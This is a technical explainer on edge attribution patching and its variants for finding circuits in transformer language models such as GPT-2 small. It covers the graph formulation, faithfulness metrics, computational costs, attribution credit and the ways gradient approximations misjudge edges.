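# Edge attribution patching and its integrated-gradient variants

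## Circuits, edges and activation patching

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates how much each connection inside a neural network contributes to the network's performance on one task. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Researchers in this field often look for a circuit, a small part of the network that they claim accounts for the behaviour by itself. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) introduced EAP as a fast substitute for activation patching, a slow experiment in which the researcher overwrites one connection at a time and records how the output changes. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) combined EAP with integrated gradients,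 an older technique for tracing a network's output back to its input, and named the result EAP-IG. Both methods approximate activation patching, which requires representing the model as a graph.

### A transformer as a graph

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words). It turns each token into a vector, called an embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. GPT-2 small, the model that circuit researchers study most often, has 117 million parameters and 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP. After the last layer, the model turns the last token's vector into logits, one raw score for every token in its vocabulary,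 which it converts to probabilities for the next token.

Each attention head and MLP adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which starts out as the embedding. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) writes this step for an attention layer as x → x + y, where x is the stream and y is the sum of the outputs of the layer's heads. Because components only add to the stream, the input to any component is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier components.

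That sum makes the graph possible. Its nodes are the input embedding, the heads, the MLPs and the logits. An edge (u, v) carries the output of node u into the input of node v, and every node has an edge to every later node, even across many layers. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) points out that the running model never computes these edges individually. It keeps only the sum, which the edges split into the contributions of individual nodes.

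Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. This is more than the number of pairs among its 158 nodes because each edge into a head comes in three versions, one each for the query, key and value. The query and key together determine which positions the head attends to, and the value determines what it copies from them. A head in layer l, counting from 0, has 13l + 1 nodes before it. Summing over twelve layers of twelve heads with three inputs each gives 31,320 edges into heads. Another 1,014 edges go into the MLPs and 157 into the logits. The total for heads is consistent with *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), a study of how GPT-2's heads feed into one another, which uses the same three channels and has 28,512 candidate edges between heads. The remaining 2,808 edges into heads start at the embedding or at an MLP.

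Each edge in this count covers all token positions. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) gives each position its own edges, because a head may matter at one position and be irrelevant at the others. Most work on EAP does not separate positions, and the graph with 32,491 edges is the usual setting.

A circuit is a subgraph that connects the input to the logits and is claimed to account for the model's behaviour on one task. For the first task below, Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 attention heads by hand. Conmy and colleagues count 1,041 edges in that circuit, about 3% of all edges in the edge graph.

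### Clean and corrupted inputs

Researchers define a task with pairs of prompts and a metric computed from the model's output. In each pair, the clean prompt elicits the behaviour, and the corrupted prompt closely matches it but elicits a different answer. Comparing the two runs isolates whatever the model uses to tell the prompts apart.

The best-studied task is indirect object identification (IOI), from Wang and colleagues. One clean prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a bottle to", and the right continuation is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov corrupt the prompt by replacing the second "John" with a third name, such as "Sally". Mary and John then each occur once, so the prompt no longer indicates which of them should come next.

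The metric for IOI is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov measured an average of 3.80 on clean prompts and 0.03 on corrupted ones. The difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so a value of 3.80 makes "Mary" about 45 times as probable as "John", while 0.03 makes the two names almost equally probable.

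*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) introduced the second task, Greater-Than. The prompt is a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", and any two digits above 41 complete it correctly. In the corrupted prompt, the start year is 1701. A component that normally raises the probability of years after 41 will now raise the probability of years after 01, including 02 to 41, which are wrong answers to the clean prompt.

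Greater-Than has dozens of right answers, and here the logit difference becomes awkward, since logits are not normalised and adding them up means little. The task therefore uses the probability difference:

probability difference = (total probability of all years above 41) − (total probability of all years up to and including 41)

The probability difference used for Greater-Than runs from −1 to 1. GPT-2 small scores 0.81 on clean prompts and −0.46 on corrupted ones, with both scored against the clean prompt's answers. Corruption thus pushes the model towards wrong answers on Greater-Than, whereas on IOI it leaves the model undecided. For tasks with a single right answer, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov use the logit difference, because earlier work had reported that the probability difference can hide components that lower performance. Both tasks can be corrupted in other ways, and the choice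 of corruption affects which circuit is found.

### Patching one edge

Activation patching asks what would happen to the output if one edge carried its corrupted value and everything else started from the clean prompt. The researcher first runs the model on the corrupted prompt and stores the output z′(u) of every node u. Then the model runs on the clean prompt, except that the input of one node v contains z′(u) in place of the clean output z(u). All other nodes still receive z(u). From v onwards the model computes as usual, so the change in v's output spreads to later nodes and finally to the logits. The effect of the edge is

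effect of (u, v) = metric with the edge patched − metric on the clean run

For example, suppose three earlier nodes add 2, 1 and 4 to the stream, so the clean input to v is 7 (real outputs are long vectors). If the second node would have added −3 on the corrupted prompt, patching its edge to v changes v's input to 2 − 3 + 4 = 3. Any other node that takes in the same three outputs still receives 7.

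Patching a single edge isolates one component's direct effect on another. Hanna, Liu and Variengien illustrate this with MLP 10 in GPT-2 small, whose output goes directly to the logits and also to the attention heads and MLP of layer 11. Replacing the output everywhere would mix the direct effect with layer 11's response. By patching only the connection to the logits, they could attribute any change in the probability difference to MLP 10's direct contribution. They repeated this for every head and MLP and found that MLPs 8 to 11 and one attention head in layer 9 made the strongest direct contributions to the answer.

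Even exact patching can miss edges that matter, because it tests each edge while all the others are intact, and some parts of a model matter only when others are disabled. Wang and colleagues found "backup" heads in GPT-2 small that do not normally copy the right name to the output but start to do so when the usual heads are disabled. Patching the edges out of a backup head one at a time should show little effect, although a circuit without the usual heads would depend on those edges.

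### What patching costs

Activation patching requires a separate forward pass, or complete run of the model from input to logits, for each edge. For GPT-2 small this means 32,491 passes for each pair of prompts, and using the 1,000 IOI sentences that Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov generated would mean processing more than 32 million prompts. In larger models, each pass takes longer and there are more edges. The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of layers, so a model with the same layout as GPT-2 small but 24 layers instead of 12 would have 134,245 edges.

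These computing demands have limited the experiments. Syed and colleagues ran repeated activation patching only for their third task, completing docstrings (the descriptions that programmers write inside code), which they studied in a smaller language model. They left it out for IOI and Greater-Than because it required too much computation on GPT-2 small. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov did run it on GPT-2 small, but lacked the computing power to run it on models with 1.5 and 2.8 billion parameters. The measurement that EAP approximates is therefore often missing in the cases where the approximation would be most useful.

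Conmy and colleagues automated the search with Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC). The algorithm starts at the logits and works backwards, corrupting one edge at a time and permanently removing it if this raises the KL divergence (a measure of how far the pruned model's output probabilities lie from the full model's) by less than a chosen threshold. The edges left at the end are the circuit. On Greater-Than, ACDC kept 68 of some 32,000 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand. But Atkinson and Prakash (2024) explain in their teaching notes, *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, that each test still takes a forward pass, so ACDC also becomes impractical on large models. Atkinson thinks the algorithm matters less than the idea that came with it, that circuit discovery can be automated and the automation evaluated against known circuits.

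### Faithfulness

Known circuits exist for only a handful of tasks, and the people who found them may have missed edges or included useless ones. A second way of judging a circuit does without them: corrupt every edge outside the circuit and see whether the model can still do the task. In this test the input of each node v is

input of v = sum over all edges (u, v) of [ i · z(u) + (1 − i) · z′(u) ]

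where i is 1 for an edge inside the circuit and 0 for an edge outside it. Here z(u) is the output of u in the run under way, which may itself be partly corrupted, since u too receives corrupted inputs from outside the circuit. With every edge in the circuit, the formula gives the ordinary clean run, and with none it gives the corrupted run.

Metrics have different scales, so Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov normalise the outcome. Let m be the metric for the circuit, b the metric of the whole model on clean inputs and b′ its metric on corrupted inputs. Then

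faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

An IOI circuit with a logit difference of 3.00 has a faithfulness of (3.00 − 0.03) / (3.80 − 0.03) = 0.79. On Greater-Than, where the corrupted baseline is −0.46, a circuit that gives right and wrong years equal total probability has a probability difference of 0 but still scores (0 + 0.46) / (0.81 + 0.46) = 0.36, because 0 is above the baseline.

The same point affects comparisons between papers. Hanna, Liu and Variengien's hand-built Greater-Than circuit had a probability difference of 72.7%, which is about 89% of the full model's 81.7%. The normalised score would be about 0.93, using the corrupted baseline of −0.46 from the later paper. When they instead corrupted the circuit and left the rest of the model clean, the probability difference fell to −36.6%. This is evidence that the model relies on the circuit, which a high faithfulness score alone would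 not establish.

Faithfulness can also exceed 1. GPT-2 small contains heads that lower the logit of the correct name in IOI, so a circuit that leaves them out can produce a larger logit difference than the whole model. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found a median faithfulness well over 100% for one version of the IOI circuit. They also showed that the score changes with the details of how the rest of the model is disabled, so a faithfulness value means little unless it is reported with what replaced the missing edges.

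### Scoring a method across circuit sizes

A circuit with more edges will usually be more faithful, and the whole model is perfectly faithful by definition. A comparison between two methods at a single size can turn on which size the researcher happened to pick. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, avoid this by plotting faithfulness f(k) against k, the proportion of the model's edges that the circuit contains, and taking areas:

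CPR = ∫ f(k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk, both from k = 0 to k = 1

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and the line at 1, and 0 is best. The benchmark measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and joins the points with straight lines.

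CPR and CMD differ in how they score a circuit that outperforms the model. Between k = 0.2 and k = 0.5, a constant faithfulness of 1.2 adds 0.36 to CPR, while a constant faithfulness of 0.8 adds 0.24. Both add 0.06 to CMD, because both are 0.2 away from the model's own behaviour. CPR therefore suits finding the components that help with a task, while CMD suits describing everything the model does on the task, including what hurts its performance.

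Suppose a worthless method produces circuits with zero faithfulness until they contain half of the edges, after which faithfulness rises linearly to 1. The area under the curve is 0.25, so CMD is 0.75, the same value that Mueller and colleagues measured for randomly scored edges on IOI in GPT-2 small. A drawback of both measures is that circuits with up to a tenth of the edges take up only a tenth of the horizontal axis, so the small circuits that a person could hope to study, those with 1 or 2% of the edges, have little effect on the total.

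### Gradients and the backward pass

EAP avoids the thousands of forward passes by using gradients. If a small increase of 0.001 in one number in the input of node v raises the metric by 0.002, with everything else held fixed, the metric has a slope of 2 with respect to that number. The gradient at v is the list of these slopes, one for every number in v's input.

A backward pass removes the need to make these small changes one at a time. After a forward pass, the software starts from the metric and works back through the layers, multiplying the slope of each step by the slopes it has already found for the later steps. Engineers use the same procedure to compute the updates when they train a network. One backward pass gives the gradient at the input of every node, and Syed and colleagues get all the gradients EAP needs from that single pass, however many edges the graph has.

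A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to an activation at its current value, but activation patching replaces an edge's entire activation, often with a very different one. EAP multiplies the full change by the gradient, which assumes that the gradient stays the same from the clean value to the corrupted one.

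## How edge attribution patching scores every edge at once

Assuming a constant gradient amounts to a first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces a curved function with a straight line (or a flat plane, when there are many inputs) that touches it at one point. Let x be the input of node v on the clean prompt, and let L be the loss, here minus the metric, so that a higher loss means worse performance. If v's input changes by d, the loss becomes

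L(x + d) = L(x) + d · ∇L(x) + terms in the square and higher powers of d

Here ∇L(x) is the gradient of the loss at v's input, and the dot means multiplying two vectors number by number and adding up the products. Patching the edge (u, v) swaps u's clean output for its corrupted one and leaves the rest of v's input alone, so d is exactly z′(u) − z(u). Dropping the higher powers leaves the EAP score:

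EAP score of (u, v) = (z′(u) − z(u)) · ∇L(x)

The score estimates how much the loss would rise if the edge carried its corrupted value. A positive score means corrupting the edge should hurt performance, and a negative score means it should help. Syed and colleagues differentiate the task metric instead of the loss, which flips the sign of every score but not its size.

### One gradient for all edges into a node

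In this formula, the difference z′(u) − z(u) depends only on the sending node, and the gradient depends only on the receiving node. Neither has to be computed separately for each edge, so the method can score 32,491 edges using measurements on 158 nodes.

The gradient at the receiver v can be used for all its incoming edges because v's input is the sum of what those edges carry. Raising the first number in u's output by 0.001 on the edge into v raises the first number in v's input by 0.001, whichever node u is. The gradient of the loss with respect to what an edge carries therefore equals the gradient with respect to v's whole input. Syed and colleagues give the example of an edge from a head in layer 0 to the query input of a head in layer 1. The gradient for that edge equals the gradient at the query input, which the backward pass already computes.

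But the gradient must cover only the effects that pass through v. The residual stream that feeds v also continues to every later component, so an ordinary gradient with respect to the stream would add up the effects through all of them. Neel Nanda's post *Attribution Patching* (2023), which proposed the node version of the method and sketched the edge version, suggests imagining a copy of the stream just before v that only v reads. Everything else reads the original, and EAP uses the gradient with respect to the copy.

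### A worked edge

Suppose each node outputs a vector of two numbers, and node v's input is the sum of the outputs of two earlier nodes, u and w. On the clean prompt, u outputs (1, 2) and w outputs (2, 0), so v's input is (3, 2). If we call this input (p, q) and the rest of the network computes the metric pq from it, the metric is 6 and the loss is −pq = −6.

The slope of −pq with respect to p is −q, and its slope with respect to q is −p. At the clean input the gradient is therefore (−2, −3). If u outputs (1.5, 1) on the corrupted prompt, the difference is (0.5, −1), and the score of the edge (u, v) is

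0.5 × (−2) + (−1) × (−3) = 2

So EAP predicts that corrupting this edge raises the loss by 2. Actually patching the edge changes v's input to (3.5, 1) and the loss to −3.5, a rise of 2.5. The remaining 0.5 is the higher-order term that the expansion dropped. It arises because p and q change together and the metric multiplies them.

Scoring the edge from w requires no new gradient. If w outputs (2, 0.5) on the corrupted prompt, its difference is (0, 0.5) and its score is 0.5 × (−3) = −1.5. Patching the edge gives the same value, since only one of the two numbers changes. Edges are ranked by absolute value, so the edge from u, with a score of 2, ranks above the edge from w.

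Now add a second receiving node, t, with gradient (1, 0). Writing the two differences as the rows of one matrix and the two gradients as the columns of another, a single matrix multiplication gives all four scores:

| | into v | into t |
|---|---|---|
| from u | 2 | 0.5 |
| from w | −1.5 | 0 |

The scores are also additive, which true patching effects generally are not. The scores of the two edges into v sum to 0.5, and the formula gives the same value for corrupting both at once. With exact patching, the separate effects of 2.5 and −1.5 sum to 1, but corrupting both edges together raises the loss by only 0.75. Nanda values additivity because it lets researchers split a layer's score among its heads, or a head's score among its token positions, without running the model again. Researchers cannot add the scores of heads in different layers, however, because changing an earlier head alters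 what a later one computes.

### The algorithm

On real prompts, each node has one vector at every token position. The procedure for a pair of prompts is as follows.

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store the output z′(u) of every node.
2. Run the model on the clean prompt, store each output z(u), and take the differences z′(u) − z(u).
3. Compute the loss on the clean run and run the backward pass, which gives the gradient at the input of every node.
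4. Multiply the matrix of differences by the matrix of gradients, and add up the results over token positions.
5. Repeat for the other pairs of prompts and average the scores.
6. Rank the edges by absolute score and keep as many as the circuit should have.

If the program joins a node's vectors at all positions end to end into one long vector, and does the same with the gradients, a single product multiplies them and sums over positions. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, describe the same order of operations for another kind of language model. They sum over token positions and over the numbers in each vector, then take the mean over prompts.

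Whether absolute values are taken before or after averaging can change the ranking of edges. An edge that scores 2 on one pair of prompts and −2 on another has an average score of 0 but an average absolute score of 2. Syed and colleagues describe averaging the absolute scores of the pairs, which avoids this cancellation. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studies language models that grade text, using pairs in which corruption can raise or lower the grade. It corrects the signs of the scores before combining them, so that the two kinds of pair do not cancel each other.

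The last step uses absolute values because an edge that lowers performance is still part of how the model does the task. For IOI, Syed and colleagues found mostly negative scores on edges leaving the heads that copy the right name to the output, since corrupting those edges lowers the logit difference. Edges leaving the heads that work against the right name had mostly positive scores, so keeping only edges that help would discard them.

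A score threshold chosen for one task does not carry over to another. Syed and colleagues draw their circuits with a threshold of 0.077 for IOI and 0.009 for Greater-Than, because the two tasks' metrics have different scales. Keeping a fixed number of edges avoids this problem. The simplest way is to keep the edges with the highest scores, though later work often uses a greedy search that builds the circuit outwards from the logits.

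### Queries, keys and values

An attention head counts as three receivers because a corrupted signal may change where the head attends without changing what it copies, or the reverse. A single score for the whole head would mix the two effects. The head computes where to attend by comparing the query at one position with the keys at that position and earlier ones.

The program can get three gradients by giving the head three copies of its input and differentiating with respect to each. Nanda instead works backwards from the key vector's gradient, which the software has already computed. The key is a linear function of the input, k = x W + b, where W is a matrix of learned weights and b is a constant vector. Multiplying the key's gradient by W gives the gradient at the input, counting only effects that pass through the key. The same step works for queries and values.

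GPT-2 normalises the vector entering each head or MLP by rescaling it to a standard size, and the scaling factor depends on the whole vector. Nanda treats this factor as a constant, which keeps the relation between the stream and the key linear. This is a second approximation, in addition to the Taylor expansion.

Nanda's own results on IOI illustrate what the three channels add. Head 6 of layer 8 receives the signal about the repeated name mainly through its value input, from heads in earlier layers that detect repetition. It then affects the query inputs of the name-copying heads in later layers, so information about which name occurred twice changes where those heads attend. A graph with a single edge between each pair of heads would show these connections but not which input each one uses.

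In GPT-2 small, 157 nodes can send (the embedding, 144 heads and 12 MLPs) and 445 inputs can receive (three for each head, one for each MLP, and the logits), so the matrix product has 69,865 entries. Fewer than half of these are edges. The program discards the rest, which would run backwards or between heads in the same layer.

### What EAP costs

A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so EAP's two forward passes and one backward pass take about as much as four forward passes. On GPT-2 small, activation patching needs 32,491 passes, so EAP reduces the computation by a factor of about 8,000. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes this as reducing the number of passes from one that grows with the number of edges to a small constant. The matrix product still grows with the number of edges, but it takes little computation compared with running the model.

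Nanda makes a similar estimate for nodes in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1,200 heads. Patching each head at each of 100 token positions would take 120,000 forward passes, 30,000 times as much compute as the gradient method. He concedes that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because a sensible researcher would first patch each head at all positions together, then patch individual positions only for the heads that mattered.

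EAP gains its speed by using more memory. A forward pass alone can discard a layer's output once later layers have used it, but a backward pass needs the intermediate results of the whole clean run. EAP also stores one difference per sending node and position. GPT-2 small has 157 senders and vectors of 768 numbers, so EAP stores 120,576 numbers per token, about half a megabyte at four bytes each. A batch of 100 prompts with 15 tokens each takes roughly 0.7 gigabytes. Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, has 32 layers of 32 heads and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so it requires about 36 times as many numbers per token.

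To limit memory use, the program can multiply each gradient by the stored differences as soon as the backward pass reaches that node, then delete the gradient. It can also keep a running total of the scores and delete everything else after each batch. The matrix product saves memory too, because it sums the 768 products for each edge as it computes them. Storing those products separately for every edge would take almost 25 million numbers per token.

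### What the sum over positions hides

Adding up scores over positions gives each edge one number for the whole prompt, but this can misrank edges in two ways. An edge that scores 3 at one position and −3 at another gets a total of 0, although it may be among the most important edges at both. An edge that scores 0.2 at each of 15 positions gets a total of 3, which ranks it above an edge that scores 2.5 at the one position where the model does the relevant computation.

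Haklay and colleagues measured both problems on IOI in GPT-2 small. To measure cancellation, they ranked the edges by the sum of absolute scores over positions and again by the signed sum, in which positions can cancel. Of the top 1% of edges in one ranking, 17.1% were missing from the top 1% in the other. Repeating the same ranking on different subsets of the data changed only 3.9%, so chance variation explains little of the difference. To test for overestimation, they compared the sum of absolute scores with the largest absolute score at any one position. The top 1% differed by 17.5%, against 3.6% for different subsets. In the top 10% of edges, the disagreement was smaller, at about 12% in both tests, so both problems are worse among the edges most likely to end up in a small circuit.

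The simplest remedy is to leave out the sum. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso did this in 2024 for Mamba, a recurrent language model without attention heads, and called the method positional EAP. They used only prompt templates that put the names in the same positions every time, because position 5 has to play the same role in every prompt for its scores to be averaged.

Position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), from Haklay and colleagues, goes further by scoring the connections between positions. In a transformer, only attention moves information from one token to another, and the EAP formula covers only edges whose two ends are at the same position. For a connection from an earlier position to a later one, PEAP corrupts the key or value that the head reads at the earlier position and recomputes the head's output at the later one. It does the same for the query, corrupting it only in its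 comparison with that earlier position. The score is

PEAP score = (head's output after the change − head's clean output) · gradient at the head's output

PEAP therefore computes the head's response exactly, including any shift in where the head attends, and uses the linear approximation only for the effects after the head. But it needs a much larger graph. On IOI, GPT-2 small has on average about 593,000 edges when each position counts separately, and Llama-3-8B has about 25.7 million.

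Most real prompts do not line up by position. Haklay and colleagues handle this with a schema, a list of labelled spans that every prompt must contain in the same order. In Greater-Than, "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both fall under the label for the event, although they differ in length. PEAP adds up the scores within each span and then averages over prompts. The researchers wrote some schemas by hand and had the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet write others. Claude's first schema for Greater-Than put all four digits of the start year into one span. The circuits found with it were less faithful at small sizes than those found with the hand-written schema, which separates the last two digits from the century. When the researchers also told Claude which tokens had large gradients in the model being analyzed, it split the year the same way as the hand-written schema, and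 the difference in faithfulness was no longer significant.

PEAP's circuits reached high faithfulness with far fewer edges than circuits that ignore position on IOI, Greater-Than and a test of gender bias in how models interpret pronouns. Faithfulness here is the share of prompts on which the circuit predicts the same next token as the full model. On Greater-Than, PEAP's circuits needed orders of magnitude fewer edges. Part of the difference probably comes from how edges are counted, since a circuit that ignores position has to include each of its edges at every position, useful or not. The fixed order of spans limits the method. IOI prompts that begin "Mary and John" and those that begin "John and Mary" put the repeated name in different places, so Haklay and colleagues had to treat them as two separate datasets.

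### Who proposed what

Later papers credit EAP to different people. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, who introduced EAP-IG, credit plain EAP to Nanda's post. Haklay and colleagues credit the paper by Syed, Rager and Conmy. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* cites Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov for EAP.

The formula for edges appears in Nanda's post, which describes an unfinished project from his time at the AI company Anthropic. He gives much of the credit to his colleagues there, Chris Olah, Catherine Olsson, Nelson Elhage and Tristan Hume. Most of the post is about attribution patching for nodes, which Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) later developed in *AtP*, with Nanda as a co-author. A section on path patching, which is activation patching applied to connections, extends the idea to edges under the name "direct attribution path patching". The method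 multiplies the sender's difference by the receiver's gradient, uses matrix multiplication to do this for all pairs of nodes, and treats the query, key and value inputs separately. In a chart of scores for every pair of heads on IOI, most scores were close to zero, and the strongest connections included some of the key edges in the known circuit. Nanda calls these results preliminary and says he explored them less than he would have liked.

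His version starts from the corrupted run, takes the gradient there and estimates the effect of restoring one clean activation, whereas EAP starts from the clean run and estimates the effect of corrupting one. Nanda notes that attribution patching works in either direction, but the two directions measure different effects. Suppose that either of two heads can supply the answer alone. Restoring one of them in the corrupted run brings the answer back, so both look important, but corrupting one in the clean run changes nothing, so neither does. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso also call their method EAP but take the gradient on a run with every edge patched, which is in effect the corrupted run. Two papers that report EAP scores may therefore have measured different quantities.

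Syed and colleagues turned the formula into a method for finding circuits. They scored every edge on the clean run, ranked the edges, kept the top ones, and compared the result with known circuits and with ACDC. The project grew out of a prototype that combined ACDC with attribution patching for nodes. Conmy, who had led the work on ACDC, advised his co-authors to score edges instead. They acknowledge that their argument for needing only one backward pass is essentially the one in Nanda's section on path patching. Their paper appeared in October 2023, first at a NeurIPS workshop and a year later at the BlackboxNLP workshop. It seems fairest to credit Nanda and his colleagues with the formula, and Syed, Rager and Conmy with the algorithm, the name and the first systematic test.

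Atkinson and Prakash describe an earlier method from 2019, head importance score for pruning (HISP), which also uses a first-order Taylor expansion to estimate the effect of replacing an attention head's output. HISP scores whole heads rather than the connections between them.

### Recovering circuits that people found by hand

Syed and colleagues tested EAP on three tasks with previously published circuits: IOI and Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, and Docstring in a four-layer attention-only model. They treated each published circuit as the correct answer and measured how well each method recovered its edges.

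They compare the methods using ROC curves. For every possible circuit size, the curve plots the share of correct edges the method includes against the share of incorrect edges it includes. The area under the curve (AUC) is 1 if the method ranks every correct edge above every incorrect one, and about 0.5 if it ranks them at random. EAP has one curve and ACDC has two, because ACDC can use either the task metric or the KL divergence to decide whether to remove an edge.

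EAP had the largest area on two of the three tasks, while ACDC with the KL divergence did better on the third. EAP could not use the KL divergence, which is at its minimum of zero on the clean run. The gradient there is also zero, so every edge would get a score of zero. ACDC can use the divergence because it never takes a gradient.

EAP still had the larger area under the curve on average across the tasks, and it needed only a few passes, while ACDC needs one for every edge. Syed and colleagues found this surprising, because ACDC measures the effects that EAP only estimates, and EAP's estimates are rather poor on the Docstring task. They still recommend running ACDC on the smaller graph that EAP leaves.

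The scores also separated the IOI circuit from the rest of the model. Edges inside the published circuit had scores spread further from zero, and only six edges outside it scored above 0.25 or below −0.25. Edges from the heads that act directly on the output were easier to pick out than edges from earlier heads, such as those that detect a repeated name. The scores of the edges from these earlier heads centred on zero.

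The paper's broader claim that EAP outperforms all earlier circuit discovery methods has weaker support. The plots compare EAP with ACDC and, on Docstring, with activation patching. For other methods, Syed and colleagues rely on ACDC having already beaten them. But Atkinson and Prakash's summary of ACDC's original evaluation gives ACDC an overall AUC of 0.596, below the 0.692 of subnetwork probing, which uses gradient descent to learn which components to keep. Beating ACDC therefore does not show that EAP beats subnetwork probing.

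ROC curves can also make a method look better than it is when correct edges are rare. The IOI circuit found by hand has 1,041 edges, which leaves about 31,450 outside it. A method that finds 80% of the correct edges and includes only 5% of the incorrect ones would look good on the curve. But its circuit would contain about 830 correct edges and 1,570 incorrect ones, so almost two thirds of its edges would be wrong.

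A deeper problem is that the published circuits used for comparison exist for few tasks and, as Syed and colleagues concede, are imperfect. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov add that a circuit can share most of its nodes with one found by hand and still fail to do the task. For example, the edge from the embedding to the first MLP is often crucial to GPT-2 small's performance, but an ROC curve gives it the same weight as any other edge in the circuit, so a method could miss it and its AUC would barely fall.

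## Where a single gradient misjudges an edge

In a real network the loss usually curves between an edge's clean and corrupted values, so EAP's straight-line estimate can be too high or too low. False negatives, edges that matter but get a low score, do more harm than false positives. Kramár and colleagues point out that researchers can catch false positives with little compute by running activation patching on the few components at the top of the ranking. To find the false negatives, they would have to patch all the other components too.

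### Flat regions

The function ReLU, common in neural networks, returns its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose an edge carries a single number x and the metric is

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

This function rises with a slope of 1 until x = 1 and stays at 1 from there on. If the edge carries 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, patching it lowers the metric from f(2) = 1 to f(0) = 0, a change of 1 in size. But at x = 2 the function is flat, so the gradient is 0 and the score is

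(0 − 2) × 0 = 0

EAP therefore gives this edge the same score as an edge that has no effect. The score would still be 0 with a corrupted value of −10, even though the metric would fall by 11. Taking the gradient at the original corrupted value instead gives a slope of 1 and an estimated change of 2, twice the true change. EAP-IG addresses this by averaging gradients taken between the two inputs.

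Researchers call such a flat region saturated. Most functions inside a language model are smooth, so their gradients in these regions are usually very small rather than exactly zero. *Beyond Patching* therefore describes the problem as underestimation, where EAP gives too low a score to an edge that may be causally important.

Hanna and colleagues found a task on which EAP misses an essential edge. In subject–verb agreement (SVA), the model has to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb such as "are", and the corrupted prompt has "key" instead of "keys". EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they contained 1,000 edges. They lacked the edge from the input embedding to the first MLP, which every other method in the comparison scored highly. EAP also selected edges out of many heads without selecting any edges into them. Such heads receive only corrupted input, so the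 researchers pruned them. Pruning removed every edge from the 100-edge and 200-edge circuits and left 807 edges in the 1,000-edge circuit. A flat gradient would explain the missing edge, but Hanna and colleagues did not trace the loss along that edge, so other errors could also be responsible.

### Why EAP cannot use the KL divergence

The gradient of the KL divergence vanishes on the clean run whatever the network looks like, as its formula makes clear. Let p be the model's output probabilities on the clean prompt and q its probabilities after patching. The divergence is

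KL = Σ p(i) · log(p(i) / q(i)), summed over all tokens i

Let p be the unpatched model's output distribution and q the patched model's. The slope of the KL divergence KL(p ‖ q) with respect to the patched model's logit for token i is q(i) − p(i). Before anything is patched, q equals p, so the slope is zero for every token. The backward pass multiplies these zeros by the slopes of all earlier steps, so the gradient is zero at every node.

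Suppose the model gives two possible answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and patching an edge makes them equally likely. The divergence rises from 0 to 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19, but EAP predicts no change. On a real model, rounding might leave tiny non-zero scores that a program could still sort, but the ranking would reflect only rounding errors.

This limitation matters because the KL divergence compares whole output distributions, so, unlike task metrics, it can be used on any task without first deciding which answers count as right and wrong. *Beyond Patching* adds that researchers usually judge circuits by their KL divergence from the full model, so scoring edges with the same measure matches the evaluation. That argument does not apply to Hanna and colleagues, who judge circuits by the task metric even when they score edges with the KL divergence. EAP-IG can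 use the divergence because it takes gradients on blends of the clean and corrupted inputs, where the output differs from the clean output.

### Curvature and the Docstring check

An edge can also have a large gradient that soon shrinks. Syed and colleagues looked for this on the Docstring task, where the model was small enough for them to compare EAP's scores with exact patching effects. They found a fairly weak relationship, with a straight line fitted to the two sets of values explaining only 27% of the variation (R² = 0.27).

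Syed and colleagues conclude from the fitted line's slope of 0.531 that EAP overestimates effects by about a factor of two, but the slope alone is weak evidence for this. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the slope equals the correlation times the ratio of the two standard deviations. An R² of 0.27 corresponds to a correlation of 0.52, so a slope of 0.531 implies that the scores and the true effects have almost equal standard deviations. EAP seems to have produced scores with about the right spread but often assigned them to the wrong edges.

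The evidence for overestimation is better at individual outliers. Syed and colleagues moved the activation of one outlying edge gradually from its clean value to its corrupted value and recorded the logit difference at each point. Fully corrupting this edge slightly raised the logit difference, but EAP predicted a larger rise. The curve was concave: it was steepest at the clean end and then bent downwards. If λ is the fraction of the way to the corrupted value, a simple curve of this shape is

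change in metric = 2λ − λ²

At λ = 0 the slope is 2, so EAP predicts a rise of 2. At λ = 1 the actual rise is 1.

A concave curve can also make an edge look less important than it is. If the change in the metric is −λ − λ², EAP predicts a fall of 1, but the metric falls by 2. Because EAP ranks edges by absolute score, it would rank this edge too low and the first edge too high.

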